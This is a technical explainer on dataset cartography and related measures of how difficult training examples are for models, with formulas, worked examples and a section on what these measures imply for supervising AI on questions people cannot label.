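# Dataset cartography and model-defined difficulty of training examples

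## What makes a training example easy or hard

Dataset cartography is a method for sorting the examples in a training set by how a model behaves on them during training. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for language tasks. Its maps separate examples into those the model gets right early and consistently, those on which its predictions fluctuate, and those it keeps getting wrong. Researchers use such maps to choose training data and look for labelling mistakes. They also use the maps, or scores like them, to decide which questions count as hard. That last use needs some care, because a question that is hard for a model can be trivial for a child, or the other way round.

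A labelled dataset is a collection of inputs, each with a recorded answer called the gold label, whether or not it is correct. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) got its gold labels. Crowd workers read existing descriptions of scenes, mostly photo captions, and wrote a second sentence to fit each of three given labels, which produced about 570,000 sentence pairs. For a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and any label chosen by at least three of the five people, including the original writer, became the gold label. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. No label won three votes on 2% of them, and the majority overruled the original writer on 6.8%. Most of the training pairs never went through this check, so their gold label is one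 worker's opinion.

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1, and predicts the label with the highest probability. Cartography uses the probability of the gold label, which is more informative than whether the prediction is correct. For example, two models that give the gold label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are both correct, but the one at 0.51 is only barely correct.

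The training algorithm goes through the data in small batches and after each one adjusts the model's parameters so that the gold labels become a little more probable. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. Most language experiments in this field use fine-tuning, which takes a model already trained on a large body of text and continues its training on labelled examples of one task. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, for five or six epochs depending on the dataset, and recorded each example's gold-label probability at every epoch. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence and their standard deviation is its variability, and these two measures are the axes of the map.

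After training, the model is tested on examples it has not trained on. An in-distribution test set comes from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test set is collected independently. The difference matters because a model can pick up habits of one source, such as a favourite phrasing, that have little to do with the task. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on all of SNLI, it scored 92.0% on SNLI's own test set and 61.8% on NLI Diagnostics, a separate set of handcrafted pairs. Unfamiliarity does not explain the whole drop, because the diagnostic pairs were written to probe particular kinds of inference.

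### Two tasks

SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of determining whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives three training pairs that share the premise "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane." The hypothesis that the person is outdoors on a horse is an entailment, the hypothesis that the person is in a diner ordering an omelette is a contradiction, and the hypothesis that the person is training the horse for a competition is neutral, because it could be true but doesn't follow from the premise.

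The other task comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed as a test of machine understanding. Its stock example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The task is to say what "it" refers to, which here is obviously the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase, although the grammar and word order stay the same. WinoGrande is a much larger crowdsourced dataset based on the challenge, with about 40,000 training items. It replaces the pronoun with a blank and offers two words to fill it. People get 94% of its items right, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), a later study of the dataset.

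The difficulty of a question depends on who or what has to answer it, so a difficulty score is incomplete without that information. The original Winograd Schema Challenge is an example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the designers wanted sentences so natural that a reader would not even notice the ambiguity. When they ran the challenge as a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. By November 2019, a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 questions. The task had been easy for people all along, but for machines it went from nearly impossible to fairly easy within about three years.

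### Hard for people, hard for a model

Hardness can be defined by people's ability to label the data correctly, as in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). By this definition, a question might be hard because only specialists can answer it, because people need a long time, or because they finish unsure of their answer. Experts might also disagree with each other while agreeing that a right answer exists, or the reliable way to get the answer, such as running an experiment, might be too expensive. Nobody measures all of this for every question, so researchers use stand-ins such as the question's school grade level, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps, or sometimes just the question's length.

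The alternative is to run one or more models and compute a score from what they do. In cartography this gives three regions, and SNLI has examples of each:

- **Easy-to-learn** (high confidence, low variability). The premise has four musicians playing in the street while a young man on a bike listens. The hypothesis has a kid in a car going through a drive-through. The gold label is contradiction.
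- **Ambiguous** (high variability). A smiling woman in a blue apron stands in front of a pile of bags and boxes, and the hypothesis is that she is wearing a red dress. The gold label is neutral.
- **Hard-to-learn** (low confidence, low variability). A group of men are driving a blue car on a track, and the hypothesis is that one woman is driving it. The gold label is entailment.

The blue-car pair is very easy for a human reader. It is a contradiction, as Swayamdipta and colleagues also judge, and the gold label is wrong. Low confidence here means that the model repeatedly gave the gold label a low probability during training, and on this item the model was right. An example can therefore be in the hard-to-learn region because an annotator made a mistake, even if the question is easy.

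Wrong labels do not explain every hard example, though. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) scored questions by the right and wrong answers of thousands of language models, then sorted each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. They looked through samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling. One question in the hardest bin, from a set of American school science tests, was written for third graders. It asks what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The answer is that it speeds up, but Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two fairly large models, both got it wrong. Both models correctly answered an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river, which was in the easiest bin.

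School grade is arguably a weak measure of human difficulty, because it records when a topic comes up in the curriculum. Most adults would probably find the dam question no harder than the ball question. Studies that use human answers are therefore more persuasive. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with human solvers on word puzzles. The models missed some words, including "data" and "papa", over 92% of the time, even though more than 80% of people found them and the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary.

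Models, including newer ones, can also solve examples that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, all three human judgements collected were wrong for 43 items, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of them. The researchers examined these items by hand and found no single cause. Model accuracy generally rose with the number of people who got an item right, so difficulty for people and difficulty for models are related but not interchangeable.

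How hard a question is for a model may depend partly on what its training text covered. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of French trivia, average model accuracy fell from 0.60 on beginner questions to 0.48 on expert ones, broadly in line with the difficulty levels people had assigned. On the topics where models did worst, however, their accuracy stayed close to random guessing at every level, while the accuracy of five French speakers declined gradually from beginner to expert. The human panel was small, but a plausible explanation is that the models had seen almost nothing about these topics, which would make beginner questions as hard for them as expert ones.

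### From curricula to data maps

Researchers were ordering training examples by difficulty long before dataset cartography. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) borrowed from schooling the idea of starting a model on easy examples and gradually adding harder ones. They traced the idea back at least to a 1993 experiment by Elman, in which a network learned a simple grammar, and noted that others had since seriously questioned Elman's conclusions.

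In one of their own experiments, the researchers trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Some runs began with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The best results came from runs that spent 128 epochs, half of the maximum, on these regular shapes before switching to the full variety. To check whether the gain came just from seeing more pictures in total, the researchers also trained a network on both sets mixed together from the start. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum.

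The researchers themselves decided that a square is easier than a rectangle. They acknowledged that they had offered no general definition of an easy example, and they chose a definition by hand for each task.

Sorting examples by hand is practical for geometric shapes but not for half a million sentence pairs, so other methods use the model to judge difficulty. Self-paced learning treats an example as easy if the current model has a low loss on it (the loss is a penalty that grows as the gold label's probability falls) and trains on those examples first. Hard example mining instead favours examples with a high loss. Both can work. *Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) suggests that favouring easy examples helps when the data contain many wrong labels or outliers, while favouring hard ones speeds up training when the data are clean.

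Chang and colleagues wanted a rule that would work whether or not a dataset was clean, since this is often unknown in practice. They reasoned that examples the model always gets right with high confidence probably have little left to teach it, while those it always gets wrong may be too difficult or noisy to be useful. One of their methods therefore favoured the examples in between by giving extra weight to those whose gold-label probability had varied most during training so far. They reported reductions in test error of between 1% and 18%, even on training sets with few labelling errors. Their measure of variation is nearly the same as the variability plotted in the 2020 maps.

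*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted how often a model forgets each example, meaning that it classifies the example correctly at one point in training and wrongly the next time it comes up. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images were "unforgettable", which means the model learned them and never forgot them in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the figure was 31.3%. When the study changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images at random, the images with false labels were forgotten most, and none of them was unforgettable. Correctly labelled pictures with unusual features were also forgotten often. A high count might therefore indicate either a wrong label or an unusual image, and the same uncertainty applies to the hard-to-learn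 region of a data map.

Swayamdipta and colleagues acknowledged both influences but used the scores differently. Chang and colleagues had kept every example and adjusted its weight during training, whereas the 2020 study divided the dataset into regions and trained a new model on each to see what each kind of example contributes. The meaning of "easy" had also shifted, from a researcher's judgement about shapes in 2009 to a statistic from a training log in 2020.

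### Questions that people cannot label

A model-defined measure of difficulty may be enough for someone who only wants a better training set, but using the word "difficulty" in research on supervising AI as well causes problems.

Developers steer language models largely by rewarding outputs that human evaluators rate highly, which works as long as the evaluators can tell good from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Hase and colleagues cite a less exotic case that already exists: specialised physics problems on which people who have a doctorate, or are working towards one, are wrong as much as 40% of the time.

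One response is to make the checking easier, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this approach for research tasks with no clear success criterion. Another response, called easy-to-hard generalization, is for people to label only the easy cases and train the model on those, in the hope that what it learns carries over to the hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes this from the setup that Burns and colleagues studied, in which a weak model supplies unreliable labels for hard tasks.

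It is still unclear whether this hope is justified. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind, and methods that use no labels, on datasets designed to be difficult. Some datasets had features that were more salient to the model than truth, and one included questions with no definite answer. No method was reliable across these challenges.

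Testing the hope requires a set of hard questions, and the ones that matter for the supervision problem are those that people cannot label reliably. A model's difficulty score may not identify them. A hard set chosen by model failure may well include the rolling ball, which any science teacher could label in seconds, and the blue car, where the only problem is the label. Doing well on such a set would be weak evidence about how a model would do on a million lines of code. Hase and colleagues argue similarly that human measures are the more realistic choice when human and model difficulty are not strongly correlated.

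There is also a reasonable argument for measuring difficulty with a model, and Hase and colleagues use it for the one model-based measure in their study. A weaker model can stand in for the human who cannot label the hard questions, and researchers can then test how a stronger model performs on them. The experiment is cheap and needs no annotators. It is informative to the extent that weak models and people fail on the same questions, and the puzzle and trivia results give some reason to doubt that they do. Burns and colleagues, who use weak models in place of people throughout their setup, list among its limitations that the errors of today's weak models may differ from the errors people will make.

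Human measures of difficulty require someone to know the correct answers. Hase and colleagues could therefore only use questions that people had already labelled reliably, and they caution that their results may not extend to cases such as unsolved scientific questions. Cartography has the same limit because confidence is the probability of the gold label, so a question that nobody can label has no confidence score and cannot be mapped.

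## Computing a data map from a training run

A data map comes from a single training run on the whole labelled dataset. Swayamdipta and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the model on the full training set, shuffling the items before every epoch.
2. At the end of each epoch, record the probability the model gives to each item's gold label.
3. After the last epoch, compute each item's confidence, variability and correctness from these probabilities.
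4. Plot the items with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis, and use colour or marker shape to show correctness.

The map covers only items that the model trains on. So to score SNLI's development set, which researchers normally hold back for checking a model, Swayamdipta and colleagues had to train on the training and development sets combined. Their plot of the SNLI map shows a random sample of 25,000 items out of about 550,000.

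A copy of the "Dataset Cartography" code on GitHub reads one file per epoch. For every item, the file holds an identifier, the position of the gold label and the model's logits, which are its raw scores for the possible labels. The usual way to turn logits into probabilities is to exponentiate each one and divide by the sum of the exponentials. Any training software that writes these files will work. The copy also includes the coordinates of every item in the four published maps, so a researcher who only needs the RoBERTa-large map of SNLI or WinoGrande can skip the training run.

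The second step, read strictly, requires an extra pass over the training set after each epoch, with the model's parameters frozen. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) describes such passes over 60,000 items. It takes less compute to save the probabilities that the model already computes when each item comes up in training, but items early in an epoch then get their scores from a slightly less trained model than items late in the same epoch. Shuffling partly evens this out, but five or six epochs are too few for it to do so completely.

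### Confidence, variability and correctness

Suppose that training lasts n epochs and that the model gives an item's gold label the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The three scores are:

confidence μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

variability σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (pₙ − μ)²] / n )

correctness = (number of epochs in which the model predicts the gold label) / n

Because confidence refers to the gold label, an item has a confidence of at most 0.03 if the model assigns 97% probability to a wrong label throughout training. Some statistics packages divide by n − 1 when they compute a standard deviation, which makes every variability about 10% larger with six epochs. The ranking of the items stays the same, but the values no longer match published ones.

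The table below has four invented items from a task with two possible labels, such as WinoGrande. With two labels, the model is correct whenever the gold label's probability is above 0.5.

| Item | Gold-label probability in epochs 1 to 6 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 6/6 |
| Wavering | 0.30, 0.75, 0.20, 0.85, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 3/6 |
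| Hard | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0/6 |
| Learned late | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 3/6 |

For the wavering item, the probabilities add up to 3.40, and dividing by six gives a confidence of 0.57. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.458. Dividing by six gives 0.076, and the square root of that is the variability, 0.28. In a task with three labels, the same item could have a correctness of 4/6, because a probability of 0.40 is the highest if the other two labels have 0.30 each.

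On the map, the easy item is at the top left and the hard one at the bottom left. The other two are further right, and the item the model learned late is the furthest right. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe the model as indecisive about high-variability items. That description fits the wavering item, whose prediction changes in every epoch, but not the late one, which the model got wrong for three epochs and right in every epoch after that.

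Confidence, variability and correctness cannot separate these two cases because they do not depend on the order of an item's six probabilities. The forgetting count, which Toneva and colleagues introduced in 2018, does depend on order and can tell the items apart, since the model forgets the wavering item twice and never forgets the late one. A researcher who wants to interpret items in the ambiguous region as wavering should therefore check their individual trajectories, or at least compute the forgetting count.

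### Why the map is curved

Most points on a published map are at the top left. The others tend to follow an arc that bulges to the right at medium confidence and returns to the left edge at the bottom. Swayamdipta and colleagues call this shape a bell curve, while *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) calls it an inverted C. Part of the shape follows from arithmetic and would appear with any dataset.

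The square of the variability equals the mean of the squared probabilities minus the square of their mean:

σ² = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / n − μ²

Each probability is between 0 and 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger. The mean of the squares is therefore at most μ, which gives

σ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ), and so σ ≤ √(μ(1 − μ))

Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove the bound in the same way in *Hidden Cartographer* and note that it never exceeds 0.5. On the map, the bound is a half circle of radius 0.5, centred on the left edge at a confidence of 0.5. No item can lie outside it, and an item lies on it only if all its probabilities are 0 or 1.

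The two axes are therefore not independent. An item with a confidence of 0.97 cannot have a variability above about 0.17, and a variability of 0.4 requires a confidence between 0.2 and 0.8. In any dataset, highly variable items always have middling confidence. The late item in the table has a variability of 0.41, fairly close to its limit of 0.50.

The bound would allow points anywhere in the half circle, but they follow an arc. To land in the middle of the left edge, an item would need a probability near 0.5 in every epoch. Training makes this unlikely, because it keeps raising the gold label's probability, and a large model eventually fits most of its training items. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the points were more scattered and the regions less distinct on SNLI maps from weaker models, and they suggest that these models can't fit the data as closely.

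An item that stays at 0.5 throughout is also the basis of an objection to using variability as a measure of ambiguity. In a two-label task the model is as unsure as it can be about such an item, yet the item's variability is zero. Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, raise this problem and split the quantity μ(1 − μ) into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = σ² + the mean of p(1 − p) across epochs

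The first part is the squared variability. The second part is large when the individual probabilities are close to 0.5, and Seedat and colleagues use it in place of variability in a method they designed for tabular data such as patient records. The second part also equals the gap between σ² and its maximum, so it measures how far inside the boundary an item lies.

Under the mean of p(1 − p), the wavering item in the table becomes more ambiguous than the late one (0.17 against 0.08), which is arguably closer to the ordinary meaning of "ambiguous". Seedat and colleagues go further and call this part aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from the data and that more data would not remove. A single model's probabilities are weak evidence for that, because a model too small for the task may also give probabilities near 0.5 on items that a better model would classify confidently.

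### Where one region ends

The regions have no natural borders, so Swayamdipta and colleagues rank the items and label the third of the dataset with the highest variability ambiguous and the third with the lowest confidence hard-to-learn. They use the third with the highest confidence as a comparison set of easy items. Lago and colleagues also use thirds. In the 2020 code, selecting by "confidence" returns the hard items, and getting the easy ones requires an extra option called "worst".

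Because the subsets are selected by rank, a third of every dataset counts as hard-to-learn, even if the model has learned nearly all of it. The vast majority of SNLI is in the easy-to-learn region, so the lowest third by confidence probably includes many pairs that the model learned easily. The subsets can also overlap, because the hard-to-learn third is selected by confidence alone. An item like the late one in the table could be in both that third and the ambiguous third.

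Other studies use fixed thresholds. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* divides items into four levels of difficulty by their mean confidence. Seedat and colleagues call an item easy if its confidence is above an upper threshold and hard if its confidence is below a lower one, provided in both cases that its aleatoric uncertainty is below the dataset's median. All other items are ambiguous, so at least half of any dataset is ambiguous under this rule, compared with exactly a third in the 2020 selection. The share of ambiguous items therefore can't be compared directly across studies.

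Ranks are better for comparing what a model learns from different regions, because they produce subsets of the same size and the amount of training data affects performance. Thresholds make more sense for comparing datasets, since "low confidence" then means the same range of values in each.

Some selections follow neither rule exactly. In *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) took thirds and halves of their datasets by rank, then swapped some items so that each subset included every word in the full dataset. Qin and colleagues rank items without using regions, by a weighted sum of confidence and variability with a penalty for distance from the median on either score.

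### How long to train and when to record

In the 2020 study, the models for SNLI and WinoGrande trained for six epochs. Five were enough for the other two datasets: MultiNLI, which extends SNLI's task to more genres of text, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Correctness is a coarse score with so few epochs. Six epochs allow only seven values, so thousands of items will tie.

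Repeating the run with another random seed changes the scores only moderately, but changing the number of epochs can change an individual item's scores a lot. If training had stopped after three epochs, the late item in the table would have had a confidence of 0.07 and a variability of 0.02, which would make it hard-to-learn. If training had continued for six more epochs with the probability staying at 0.99, its confidence would have risen from 0.46 to 0.72. Papers that report confidence or variability should therefore include the number of epochs used to calculate them.

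Early stopping is still an option when computing power is limited. On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found a high correlation between variability from shortened runs and variability from a run to convergence, the point where further training changes little. This supports using a shortened run to rank a whole dataset. It gives less support for using one to study particular items, because some of them can change region even when the overall correlation is high. For their own experiments, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the models to convergence.

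They also counted the first epoch, reasoning that on a large training set the model has already gone through many updates by the end of it. Leaving that epoch out would mostly affect items the model learns quickly. For the easy item in the table, variability would fall from 0.03 to 0.01.

The first epoch is more of a problem for a model that starts from random parameters, because its early predictions are noisy and may depend on which items came first. İnce and colleagues trained from random parameters, so they started recording at the third epoch. They chose the last epoch by looking at the maps and at when the loss levelled off, and settled on the twentieth epoch for one dataset and the tenth for another. Another team might choose a different end point from the same maps, so it is worth checking whether the selected items change when the end point moves by a few epochs.

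Recording more often than once per epoch gives more values to average. The 2023 study of multi-source active learning recorded every half epoch, and Swayamdipta and colleagues mention recording every few training steps. They warn that the first few steps should then be left out until training has stabilised. Recording more often also takes more computing time if each recording needs its own pass. For SNLI, six passes amount to about 3.3 million predictions, and recording every half epoch doubles that.

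### Generated text

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a language model that writes its answer produces it one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. There is no single gold-label probability to record. Qin and colleagues use a length-normalised response probability instead. At each token of the gold response, the model gives that token a probability q, based on the question and the gold tokens before it. For a response of t tokens, the score for one epoch is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

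p = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₜ)^(1/t)

The formulas for confidence and variability stay the same, with this p as the value for each epoch. The bound on variability still holds, because its proof requires only that the values lie between 0 and 1.

The root in the formula corrects for length. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the plain product is 0.35 for a ten-token answer and less than 0.00003 for a hundred-token answer, so nearly all long answers would look hard. The geometric mean is 0.9 for both. Qin and colleagues leave out the instruction and question tokens so that the score measures how well the model has learned the answer. They train for five epochs, save a checkpoint (a copy of the trained parameters) after each one, and score every item with each checkpoint.

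İnce and colleagues had already used the geometric mean under the name inverse perplexity. They compared it with two other scores:

- The **arithmetic mean** of the token probabilities, which an earlier study of machine translation had used.
- **BLEU**, which measures how many short word sequences the model's own output shares with the gold response. It takes longer to compute because the model has to write out an answer to every item in every epoch.

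The arithmetic and geometric means treat a single low-probability token very differently. If a model gives three tokens of an answer a probability of 0.99 and the fourth 0.05, perhaps because the fourth is a number it gets wrong, the arithmetic mean is 0.76, which makes the example look fairly easy, while the geometric mean is only 0.47. When one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, as in a database query or a sum, the geometric mean is probably the better measure.

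The choice of score can also change which items count as ambiguous. The 2023 study included COGS, a dataset that requires models to translate artificial English sentences into logical formulas. When İnce and colleagues ranked its items by geometric mean, models trained on the most ambiguous third reached an average accuracy of 3.3%, compared with 20.3% for the arithmetic mean and 26.7% for BLEU. Results varied considerably between runs, but the size of the gap suggests that the three subsets were quite different.

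Free-form answers are also harder to score because the same answer can be worded in different ways. In classification, all the probability that doesn't go to the gold label goes to other labels, which are wrong if the gold label is right. In generation, some of it may go to other correct wordings, so a low score can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that it would have phrased it differently. Most of the data that Qin and colleagues used doesn't test this, because the gold responses are short, such as multiple-choice options, yes/no/maybe answers and sentiment labels. They removed open-ended questions from their legal dataset. Their formula is a natural extension of the 2020 one, but there is much less evidence about how it behaves on long explanations or essays.

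Readers comparing maps should also check the axes, since Qin and colleagues plot confidence horizontally and variability vertically, the reverse of the 2020 layout.

### Several labels, tokens and trees

Some classification tasks allow more than one correct label. A tweet can express both anger and disgust, for example. For such tasks, Lago and colleagues average the probabilities of all of an item's gold labels in each epoch. The item's confidence and variability are the mean and standard deviation of this average across epochs. For correctness, they divide the number of labels that the predicted and gold sets share by the number of labels that appear in either set, then average over epochs.

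Confidence and correctness can disagree in a way that is impossible with a single label. Confidence averages the probabilities of the gold labels only, so a wrong extra label doesn't reduce it. If the only gold label is anger and the model gives both anger and joy a probability of 0.95 in every epoch, the item's confidence is 0.95 but its correctness is 0.5. Items without any gold label have no confidence score.

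Averaging over labels also lowers variability. Suppose an item has two gold labels whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 in one epoch, 0.3 and 0.9 in the next, and keep alternating. Each label has a variability of 0.3, but their average is 0.6 in every epoch, so the item's variability is zero. Real labels rarely cancel out completely, but the variability of the average is never higher than the average of the separate variabilities, and it is lower unless the labels' probabilities rise and fall together.

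Lago and colleagues found this pattern in a dataset of tweets labelled with emotions. Variability was concentrated at low values and the inverted C disappeared, which they attribute to the averaging. Their other maps, which have one label per point, kept the usual shape. This makes the explanation plausible, although those maps also come from different tasks and texts. Plotting each emotion label of the tweets as its own point would test it more directly. In a multi-label task, researchers can also compute variability for each label and then average the results, which gives 0.3 instead of zero in the example above.

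In token-level tasks, the model labels every word of a sentence, for example as a noun or a verb. The researcher can keep a separate score for each word or average the scores over the sentence, and Lago and colleagues give formulas for both. Averages are convenient for choosing whole sentences to train on, but they can hide one very hard word among twenty easy ones.

The same approach works for tasks where the output is a graph. The score for an epoch is the average probability the model gives to the gold links between words. In dependency parsing, which represents the grammar of a sentence as a tree, every word has exactly one link to the word it depends on, so the task reduces to labelling each word with the right link, and the token-level formulas apply.

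Long generated responses may have the same problem as multi-label items, since their score is also an average over many parts. The geometric mean keeps length from lowering confidence, but fluctuations in individual tokens can still cancel out. In a dataset that mixes one-word answers with long paragraphs, the ambiguous third could therefore contain too many short answers. Comparing the lengths of the selected and unselected responses would be a quick check.

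## Choosing a difficulty score and the model that computes it

Data maps are one of many methods for scoring difficulty. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) lists 18 and tests 13. The most important question when choosing a method is whether the model has trained on the items it scores.

Data maps and forgetting counts score items the model is training on, so they measure how easily it fits each one. The minimum description length (MDL) score uses items the model has not trained on and measures how well other data predicts their labels. The two kinds of score can differ a lot because a large network can memorise almost anything, and can reach zero training error even on random labels, as Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. Suppose an annotator labels a picture of a bird as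 a dog. After enough epochs, the model gives "dog" a high probability for that picture, so the picture's confidence score rises. A model trained only on other pictures would probably still classify it as a bird, however long the training lasted.

### Scores for items in the training set

For the forgetting count, let aₜ be 1 when the model classifies an item correctly at its t-th appearance in training and 0 when it doesn't. Then

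forgetting count = number of appearances t with aₜ = 1 and aₜ₊₁ = 0

Toneva and colleagues check an item only when it appears in a training batch. This needs no extra passes over the data, but it misses any forgetting that reverses before the item's next appearance, so the count of forgetting events is a lower bound.

This formula gives a count of zero both to items the model never gets right and to items it gets right from the start. Toneva and colleagues therefore treat never-learned items as forgotten infinitely often when they sort a dataset. Code that leaves out this step will group the hardest items with the easiest. The count is also useful only after a long training run. In six epochs a model can forget an item at most three times, so the count is even coarser than correctness.

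The area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss and colleagues introduced, uses logits. An item's margin M in one epoch is the gold label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels, and the AUM is the average margin over T epochs:

M = z(gold) − max z(other labels)

AUM = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T) / T

The margin is positive when the model's prediction is correct. In a task with two labels, it equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the gold label's probability. Logits have no upper limit, so AUM can distinguish between items that the model has learned well. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, confidence hardly changes, but the margin grows from 4.6 to 6.9.

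Pleiss and colleagues designed AUM to find wrong labels. In the bird example, training on other pictures of birds raises the mislabelled picture's "bird" logit, which keeps its margin low. But a negative AUM doesn't prove that a label is wrong. When Pleiss and colleagues gave false labels to 40% of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures also had a negative AUM.

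A better cut-off comes from moving a random sample of items into an invented extra class, where their labels are certain to be wrong. If the dataset has N items and c classes, the sample has N / (c + 1) items, which makes the invented class about as large as the real ones. Any other item counts as mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the sample's AUMs. A second run with a different sample is needed to judge the items sampled in the first. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the model memorises many wrong labels, and together they take about as much computation as one normal run.

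Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite proposed two further scores in 2021, the gradient norm (GraNd) and EL2N, which researchers use to discard unneeded items early in training. An item's gradient describes how its loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. GraNd is the length of this gradient, so it is large for items that would change the model a lot. EL2N is the length of the error in the model's probabilities:

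GraNd = ‖ gradient of the item's loss with respect to the parameters ‖

EL2N = √( (p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_c − y_c)² )

Here pₖ is the probability of label k, and yₖ is 1 for the gold label and 0 for the others. With the usual classification loss, the differences pₖ − yₖ are the gradient with respect to the logits, which is why EL2N can approximate GraNd. EL2N also takes much less computation because it needs only the model's predictions. GraNd needs a separate gradient for every item, whereas ordinary training computes only the combined gradient of a batch.

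Both scores usually come from a single point in training. Kwok, Anand and colleagues computed them at epoch 20 of 160 in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024). The table below uses the four invented two-label items from the data-map example to show how much the choice of epoch can matter. With two labels, EL2N simplifies to √2 × (1 − p).

| Item | Times forgotten | AUM | EL2N after epoch 2 | EL2N after epoch 6 |
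|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 3.84 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Wavering | 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Hard | 0 (never learned) | −2.98 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Learned late | 0 | −0.02 | 1.34 | 0.01 |

AUM ranks these items in the same order as confidence does. The item that the model learned late has an EL2N score close to the hard item's after epoch 2, but equal to the easy item's after epoch 6.

### Scores for items the model has not seen

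Description length is an idea from data compression. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. If both have the same model, a label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so labels that the model predicts well are cheap. After each label, both retrain the model on all the labels so far. The total cost of N labels is

L = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ p_N

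where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th label according to the model trained on the labels before it. In practice, researchers retrain after large blocks of labels because retraining after each one would take too long. The total is small if a model can learn the task from few examples.

Hase and colleagues adapted this idea to score individual questions:

1. Set aside 1,000 questions, with up to 900 for training and 100 for validation.
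2. Train a model separately on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 of these questions.
3. For every remaining question, average the gold label's probability over the five trained versions.
4. Do the same with four different models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, Persimmon-8B and Llama-1-7B) and average the four results.

Each question's score is the mean of 20 probabilities, and a high score means an easy question. The 20 training runs take fairly little compute because the training sets are small and the researchers either fine-tuned with QLoRA, a method that needs little memory, or trained only a simple classifier on top of the model.

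This score is not a true code length, which encodes each label once, with whatever model is available at that point, and adds up the bits for the whole dataset. Hase and colleagues test every question at all five training sizes and weight the sizes equally. They also average the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which can change the ranking. Suppose question A has probabilities of 0.01, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 at the five sizes, and question B has 0.50 at every size. Question A is easier by average probability (0.66 against 0.50) but harder by average code length (1.59 bits against 1.00), because a label with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits to encode. Average probability is arguably better for ranking questions, since one bad prediction from a model trained on five examples affects it less.

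The method needs a fairly large dataset. Hase and colleagues applied it to ARC, a set of American school science questions, and had 3,521 questions left after setting aside 1,000. Two of their other datasets were too small, so for those they used a version without training, in which the score is the probability that the four models give the gold label when prompted with the question. The models must also be reasonably good at the task. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter models did so badly that the researchers left MDL out of their comparison of difficulty measures.

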